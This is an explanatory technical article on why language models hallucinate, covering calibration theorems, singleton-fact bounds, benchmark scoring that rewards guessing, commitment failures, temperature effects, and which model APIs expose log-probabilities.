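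They divide all plausible texts into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors. "I don't know" counts as valid. They then imagine a test in which half the texts come from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The language model can take this test if a simple rule is added: accept a text if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and reject it otherwise. The theorem is

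error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and their total probability in the training distribution.

The rule can go wrong in two ways, and each implies errors in writing:

- It may accept an error. That error makes up 1 ÷ (2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, which is more than twice as much.
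- It may reject valid texts. A calibrated model gives the rejected texts about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid ones among them can hold at most |V| ÷ |E| of it, because each has a probability of 1 ÷ |E| or less. The rest must go to errors.

For example, suppose a model has never seen a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1 ÷ 365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the rule accepts only dates with a probability above 1 ÷ 364. It rejects every date, including the right one, and so gets half the test wrong. Because the set of accepted dates is empty, the model and the training distribution both give it zero probability, and δ is 0. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1 ÷ 364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364 ÷ 365, also 99.7%.

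A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated as a predictor of text that states the birthday, so δ would be close to 1 and the theorem would guarantee nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* concludes that errors are inevitable only for base models, and that a model that makes no errors must be miscalibrated.

The model in the example invents a date almost every time, but the invention is easy to detect because each date has a log-probability of −5.90. The theorem implies that a calibrated model will make errors, though those errors can still have low probabilities. But the small models that Zucchet and colleagues trained were already too confident about people they had never seen.

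### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such errors to expect using an idea of Alan Turing's. If a birdwatcher records ten birds and two belong to species seen only once, Turing's estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%. Similarly, the share of training facts that appear exactly once indicates how often the model will have to complete a fact it has never seen.

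If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ s − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

Here s is the share of facts that appear only once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With s = 0.20, 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 = 0.18. With a million examples, it is about 0.08, so "at least 20%" is an approximation that applies to very large amounts of text.

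The bound applies to facts with no pattern behind them. It predicts few errors about the capitals of countries, which appear many times. It doesn't explain invented references, because published works also tend to appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that those errors may occur because neural networks store information less reliably than a database of titles does.

Miao and Kearns (2026), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on data they controlled. They began with very simple models that predict each item in a film record from the item before it, such as the director from the title. By changing how often records were repeated in the 10,000 training examples, they varied the share of "monofacts" (facts that appear exactly once) from 0% to 100%. The share of false records the models generated rose from about 0% to about 50%. The bound allows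 this smaller rise because miscalibration also increased.

The researchers then deliberately made models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the language model T5-Small on made-up biographies and repeated 5% of them ten times near the end of training, which reduced hallucinations by about 40%. The model's accuracy when asked for a specific fact stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving slowly without the repetition. The repeated examples drew probability away from uncertain completions, including the invented ones.

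The 40% comes from a model with a different design from today's assistants. In two GPT-2 models, whose design is closer, late repetition increased hallucination, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%. The paper's two listed reviewers also appear, from their initials and employers, to have developed the theory it tests. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) separately repeats the experiment with simple models and finds a modest and uneven decrease in hallucination. Adding random noise to protect the privacy of training data also makes the models less calibrated, but it increases hallucination. Miscalibration therefore helps only when it moves probability towards facts the model has seen.

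### Why grading rewards guessing

Post-training could teach a model to decline whenever it would otherwise invent a date. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 3% chance of being right therefore earns 0.03 points on average, while declining earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* finds that only one of ten popular benchmarks gives any credit for declining. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and models, which favours models that guess.

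A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points and declining scores 0, then answering pays off only when

p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L ÷ (1 + L)

where p is the chance of being right. A penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile only above 75%. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can take it into account.

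They tested this with four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a check in which the model answers twice and declines if its answers disagree. The first two score columns show ordinary accuracy with and without the check. The last two show scores without the check when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with check | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
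|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The check reduced wrong answers but lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When wrong answers were penalized, the check raised every model's score, whether or not the penalty was stated. Stating the penalty also helped by itself. But when the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, even with the penalty stated, which was worse than if they had declined every question.

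The incentive to guess affects the probabilities of refusals as well as answers. In the answer about Edmund Varrowby, the token "I", which usually starts a refusal, had a probability of 0.60. Training that rewards guessing could cut this to 0.10 without teaching the model anything about chemists. A low probability of refusal may reflect how developers graded the model.

*Paper close reading*, a commentary on the abstract and introduction of the 2025 version, raises two objections. The first is that leading models now hallucinate much less while their benchmark scores keep rising, which is hard to explain if post-training mainly maximizes those scores. In the commentary's test, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 both declined to give Kalai's birthday, an example taken from the paper. DeepSeek's chat model invented a date three times, but said it didn't know when the prompt offered that option. The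 second objection is that the people or models grading responses during training make mistakes. If a grader can't tell that a plausible birthplace is false, training rewards the false answer, even if the model could have given the right one.

The first objection shows that developers can reduce guessing despite the benchmarks, and Kalai and colleagues agree that hallucination rates have fallen substantially. The second matters more for log-probabilities. If the grader mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, penalizing wrong answers would not help, and training would make that answer more probable.

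### Errors with the right answer in reach

Post-training can also change how probable a wrong answer looks when the model gives the right one substantial probability. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* measures the right answer's probability by adding up the probabilities of every first token that could begin an accepted form of it. In one example, where the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral, "Saint" has a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and the total for all accepted forms is 0.501. But the most probable single token is "Mos", at 0.312, so greedy decoding starts a wrong answer.

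The study counts an error as a commitment failure if this total is at least 0.2. It covers nine post-trained models, with 3,000 questions each. The last column includes only commitment failures in which the first token didn't fit the right answer.

| Post-trained model | Commitment failures, share of errors | Wrong from the first token, share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 16% | 2.9% |
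| Qwen3.5 9B | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 41% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 10.2% |

The stricter column is better evidence that the right answer was available to the model. In about 80% of commitment failures, the answer began correctly and then went wrong, as when a model wrote "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". A high probability for "Adam" may have had nothing to do with Adam Smith. The study also marked answers by checking for an accepted form of the name, so it would count a correct answer in an unlisted form as an error made when the right answer was available.

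In base models, the wrong first token had an average probability of around 0.30 at every model size. In post-trained models, the average rose between the smallest and largest models, from 0.31 to 0.57 in Qwen (log-probabilities of −1.17 and −0.56) and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. A threshold that flagged first tokens below 0.40 would thus catch many of these errors in a large base model but miss many in its post-trained version.

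The position of the answer can also differ. Given the same short-answer prompt, the post-trained models began with the answer, while the base models wrote filler first. A score such as first-token confidence would therefore measure the choice of answer in the post-trained models but the choice of filler in the base models.

### Temperature and missing alternatives

Before picking a token, the software can sharpen or flatten the model's distribution with a setting called temperature, T:

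adjusted p(w) = p(w)^(1/T) ÷ Σ p(v)^(1/T), summed over every token v

Suppose a model gives two towns probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged, 0.5 makes them 0.90 and 0.10, and 2 makes them 0.63 and 0.37. A service may report the log-probability from before the temperature is applied (−0.29 for the first town) or after (−0.11 at a temperature of 0.5). vLLM, a popular program for running open-weight models, lets the operator choose.

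The difference is largest at low temperatures. As T approaches 0, the adjusted probability of the top candidate approaches 1, so almost every token would look certain, in true and invented facts alike, if a service reported adjusted values. A developer can check whether a service does this by sending the same prompt at two temperatures and comparing the probabilities for the first token, which change noticeably only if they are adjusted.

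Services also return only a few alternatives at each position. DeepInfra, which hosts models, returns at most 20, according to its guide *Log Probabilities*. The top ten candidates usually hold almost all the probability, so 20 is enough, but not when the distribution is flat. If a model gives all 365 birthdays the same probability and the software returns each date as one token, the top 20 hold only 5.5% of the total. Their entropy terms add up to 0.32, while the true entropy is 5.90. A token with a probability of 0.90 and a single rival at 0.10 has an entropy of 0.33, so the model's blind guess would look like a confident answer. Checking how much probability is missing from the list avoids this mistake.

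The same request can also return slightly different log-probabilities each time. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and a server may change that order depending on how many requests it processes together. A shift from −0.70 to −0.69 hardly matters unless two towns are almost tied. Then it can change which town greedy decoding picks, which makes every later probability conditional on a different town.

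### Answers after long reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the probabilities in the answer are conditional on that reasoning. Suppose a model reasons that "Varrowby" sounds northern English, considers several towns and settles on Leeds. The token "Leeds" in its answer may then have a probability of 0.99, because the model is only repeating its conclusion, and that probability doesn't reflect the uncertainty in the reasoning.

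The overall probability of an answer takes every possible chain of reasoning into account:

P(answer) = Σ P(reasoning) × P(answer | reasoning)

If the reasoning leads to Leeds in three runs out of ten and to other towns in the rest, the overall probability of "Leeds" is about 0.30. A user who sees only the final answer gets a token probability of 0.99 every time, whichever town it names.

Sampling several complete responses would reveal the disagreement, but the resulting confidence isn't reliably calibrated either. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were well calibrated when they answered maths problems immediately, but underconfident when they reasoned first. This fits the team's explanation, since a model that needs to reason usually can't predict its answer in advance. On grade-school problems, the base models' most common answer after reasoning was almost always right, even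 though many of the 50 responses gave a different one. Post-trained models were also underconfident on those problems, but overconfident on harder, competition-style ones.

### Which models return log-probabilities

OpenAI's rules depend on the model and on whether it reasons. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, part of its technical documentation, warns that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept requests for log-probabilities only with reasoning turned off. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported these results from early 2026:

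| Model | Log-probability of the chosen token | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Not supported | Not supported |
| GPT-5.1 | Yes | At least 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | Error when requesting 2 or more |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes | Error when requesting 2 or more |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | Error when requesting 2 or more, but 20 in a later test |

The errors looked like faults in the service, so OpenAI may have fixed them since. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 also lets developers turn reasoning off, so log-probabilities may be available there too. GPT-6 Astra may be more restrictive. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, warns that OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature, and in GPT-5.4 the same condition determines whether developers can set a temperature and whether they can get log-probabilities.

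Dong's guide showed that Google's own interface could return log-probabilities for Gemini in 2025, but the interface Google provides for software written for OpenAI's models may not. Jiri_Podivin reported an error with the latter in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, and a reply on Google's forum confirmed that it didn't support log-probabilities yet.

DeepSeek's V4 models reason by default. According to DeepSeek's guide *Thinking Mode*, setting a temperature while reasoning is on has no effect and causes no error, so a developer could believe the setting was working. The guide doesn't list log-probabilities among the unsupported settings. However, Apidog's *DeepSeek API*, a third-party guide, listed them as unsupported for an older reasoning model, while Apidog's *API Reference* lists them as a setting for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model. Anyone who needs log-probabilities is therefore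 safer turning reasoning off.

As of 2025, Anthropic's interface had no option for log-probabilities and xAI's did, though either company may have changed this for its newer models.

Users can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers without any of these restrictions. They can read the full distribution at every position, including in the reasoning, before or after temperature is applied. They can also supply the opening words of an answer, which a matched test of real and fictitious people would require.
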